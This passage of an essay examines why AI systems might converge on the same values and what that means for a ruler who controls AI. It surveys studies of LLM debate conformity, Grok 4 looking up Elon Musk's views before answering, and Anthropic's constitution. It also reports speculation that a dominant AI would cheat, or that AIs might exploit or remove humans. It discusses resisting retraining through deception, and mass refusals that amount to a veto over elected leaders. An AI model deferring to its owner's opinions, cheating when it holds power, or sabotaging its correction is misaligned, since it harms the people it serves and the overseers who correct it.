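A model may also change its answer for reasons unrelated to its opponents' arguments. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) separates these reasons by asking a model to reconsider alone, then showing it only the other models' answers, then showing it their reasoning as well. If the model changes its answer alone, it has reconsidered. If it changes only after seeing the others' answers, it is conforming, and if it changes only after reading their reasoning, the reasoning probably made the difference. Nobody can separate the causes as neatly for the voters who spent a weekend deliberating in Dallas,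 because they would remember the earlier conditions during the later ones.

According to *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026), individual bias and a tendency to conform can together push a whole group of language models into a biased consensus, and mixing different kinds of model makes this less likely. A ruler who asks many copies of one AI for a second opinion may therefore get the same mistake from all of them.

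In the standard mathematical models of discussion, people move towards a weighted average of one another's opinions, so three people who begin at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 on some scale can't all end up at 0.8. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) found that groups of language models sometimes did leave the range of their opening positions, so something other than averaging was influencing them. Because only some families of models did this, a habit left over from training would explain it more easily than the influence of moral truth that a moral realist might hope for.

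The order of the arguments can greatly affect a model's judgment, at least for weaker models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), models judged debates about statements that had a correct answer. Before the debate, a model called Gemma was right 77 per cent of the time. This rose to 94.8 per cent when the argument for the correct statement came first, and fell to 29.3 per cent when it came second. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such effect. Path dependence may therefore fade as models improve, which would help anyone relying on an AI to extrapolate a ruler's values. But the experiment used questions with known answers, and there are no known answers against which to check a model's final values.

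### Why models might agree

AI systems could choose alike for at least four reasons: shared training data, similar fine-tuning, selection by competition, and the discovery of moral truth. These reasons have very different consequences for a ruler's subjects.

Mazeika and colleagues suspect that models choose alike because of their training data. Companies pre-train their models on overlapping text, so the models may absorb the same attitudes as well as the same facts. This would also explain why larger models are more alike, since they learn more from the text.

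Companies also fine-tune their models for similar purposes, since they all want a useful assistant that doesn't embarrass them. *Value Drifts* (2025) followed two families of open models, Llama 3 and Qwen 3, through fine-tuning. Training on example answers generally established a model's values, and later training on preferences rarely changed them much. Pre-training is therefore less likely to be the whole explanation for the similarity between models, and the few people who write or choose the example answers may have a large influence.

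A third possibility is that many AIs, if they had to live together, might develop something like human values. The researcher Beren Millidge suggested this in a talk in December 2025. He argued that competition produced human values in the first place. Groups that cooperate beat individuals who don't, so evolution favoured affection, friendship and anger at cheats. Millidge was responding to the common fear that competition between AIs would destroy every value except the desire to win.

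A simple game shows the reasoning. Two AIs trade repeatedly, and each earns 3 in every round if both are honest. One of them can cheat and earn 5, but the other will never trust it again, and from then on it earns only 1 a round. Let *w* be the chance that there will be another round. Honesty pays better when

3/(1 − *w*) > 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*),

which is true when *w* is greater than one half. So honesty can be the best policy even for a completely selfish AI, as long as the two will probably meet again.

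Now suppose that one AI is so powerful that the other can't stop trading with it. The powerful AI can cheat in every round and earn 5 each time instead of the 3 it would earn by being honest, so it does better by cheating however long the game lasts. Millidge accepts this. His first condition for cooperative values to evolve is roughly equal power, which he says a single dominant AI destroys. His other conditions include a memory of past behaviour, gains from trade, and limited computing power, since an AI that could calculate exactly when to cheat wouldn't need a general rule against it.

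Some commenters on the published transcript thought he expected too much convergence even among equals. One pointed out that evolution could have given a tool-using social animal instincts as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's. Another thought AIs might cooperate well after getting rid of humans, whom fast and selfish competitors could easily exploit. Either way, the prime minister's AI has already won, so the argument offers her subjects very little.

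The last possible cause is that there are moral truths and that more capable minds are better at finding them. Models become more similar as they get larger, which we would expect if this were true, but also if larger models were only better at learning what people have written. The trend therefore doesn't favour either explanation.

An experiment could separate some of these causes. Researchers would need two collections of text with very different moral outlooks, such as one from societies that accepted slavery and one from societies that condemned it. They would also need two methods of fine-tuning that rewarded different values. They could then train a model on each of the four combinations, teach all four the same non-moral facts, and give them a long time to reflect before comparing their choices. If only one cause were at work, we would expect the following:

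| Models compared | If data is the cause | If fine-tuning is the cause | If moral truth is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same text, different fine-tuning | Alike | Different | Alike |
| Different text, same fine-tuning | Different | Alike | Alike |
| Different text, different fine-tuning | Different | Different | Alike |

To test the effect of competition, researchers could put copies of the four models in simulated economies, keep the most successful copies and repeat this for many generations. The models would have equal power in some economies, while one would dominate in others. If Millidge is right, the models should become more cooperative only where their power is roughly equal.

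Agreement in the bottom row would be impressive, but it wouldn't prove that the models had found moral truth. Humans wrote both collections of text, and humans may share attitudes unrelated to truth. The method of reflection might also push every model towards the same conclusions. The evidence would be stronger if the models agreed on something that neither collection nor either method of fine-tuning had favoured, and if they still agreed after hearing the arguments in a different order. The experiment would be expensive, and there may not be enough surviving text from slave-owning societies to train a capable model.

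The reason AI systems choose alike matters because a ruler can remove most of the possible causes. She can choose what text to train on and what behaviour to reward, and she has no competitors. Mazeika and colleagues have shown on a small scale that a developer can change what a model prefers. They used census data to simulate a citizens' assembly, trained a model to match the assembly's preferences, and found that its new preferences carried over to situations it hadn't trained on. The prime minister could use the same method with herself as the assembly's only member. Moral truth is the one cause she couldn't remove, and it would protect her subjects only if the AI acted on it instead of on her orders.

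### Grok and Elon Musk

In July 2025, soon after xAI released Grok 4, users noticed that it sometimes searched for what Elon Musk had said about divisive subjects, such as the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, before answering questions about them. Musk founded and controls xAI. The searches appeared in the reasoning that Grok showed users.

xAI explained that when someone asked Grok what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own. But it knew that xAI had made it, so it looked for what the company or Musk had said in order to match the company's position. xAI said that it had changed Grok's instructions to stop this.

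If that explanation is right, Grok inferred that Musk's opinion was supposed to count, without anyone ordering it to defer to him. Under a different owner, the same model would presumably have searched for that owner's opinions, so its choices would have depended on who was in charge. It would also mean that an AI could become loyal to one person without anyone planning it, and that there would be no secret instruction for investigators to find.

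But a model that looks up somebody's opinions doesn't necessarily share them. Zhang and colleagues included a request from an undecided voter asking which presidential candidate to choose. Grok 4 recommended Kamala Harris, although Musk had campaigned for Donald Trump. GPT-4.1 recommended Joe Biden. The two answers suggest that accidents of training can matter as much as an owner's wishes.

### A model that may refuse its maker

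Anthropic took a very different approach in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, which describes the character and behaviour it wants the model to have. The company tells Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic itself asks, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters.

Seizing power has traditionally required the help of many people, such as soldiers and officials, who might refuse. An AI workforce would free a would-be dictator from needing them, so Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as one of those "many hands". To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining it by a fair process or by fraud or force, whether courts, elections and a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly.

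If two rulers each ordered an AI like this to cancel an election and arrest the opposition, it should refuse both. In this respect it would choose alike whoever was in charge, because it would have stopped serving them at that point, not because the rulers had converged on anything.

One objection is that this only puts the developer's judgement in place of the ruler's. Suppose the prime minister won a fair election and wants to postpone the next one for three months because a third of the country is under water. Her AI treats this as a power grab and refuses to help. She could reasonably complain that the judgement of Anthropic, a company nobody elected, has replaced that of a leader millions of people voted for.

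The usual reply is that refusing to help gives an AI much less power than ruling would. A soldier who won't fire on a crowd doesn't take command of the army, and the prime minister can still ask her officials to postpone the election. The rule also covers Anthropic, so the company isn't claiming the power for itself. An AI that obeyed every order would also reflect its developer's judgement, in this case that whoever controls the AI should get whatever she asks for.

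This reply is fairly convincing while governments still employ people, but it gets weaker as they come to depend on AI. If one company's model runs the ministries, the police and the electoral roll, its refusal is close to a veto. Soldiers also decide individually, so some will fire while others won't, whereas a million copies of one model would probably all obey or all refuse. If the model were wrong about what is legitimate, there would be no dissenters to correct the mistake.

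It is also uncertain how closely a model will follow such a document. When Zhang and colleagues asked three models to judge whether answers complied with OpenAI's specification, any two of them agreed only about 70 per cent of the time, partly because they interpreted its principles differently. For example, two of them disagreed about whether a science curriculum that left out evolution met the standard of factual accuracy. Legitimacy is at least as hard to judge as accuracy. Huang and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.3 between the values that models claimed in a questionnaire and the values they acted on, compared with 0.4 for people.

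The constitution protects people from those who instruct Claude much better than from those who train it. Claude may object and decline, but it may not use deception or sabotage to prevent Anthropic from correcting or retraining it. There is a good reason for this rule, since a model with bad values might otherwise make itself impossible to fix. But somebody who took control of the company could then train a new model without the rule about power, and the old model isn't supposed to stop them. Similarly, a prime minister who found her AI too scrupulous could have her engineers write a different constitution instead of trying to persuade it.
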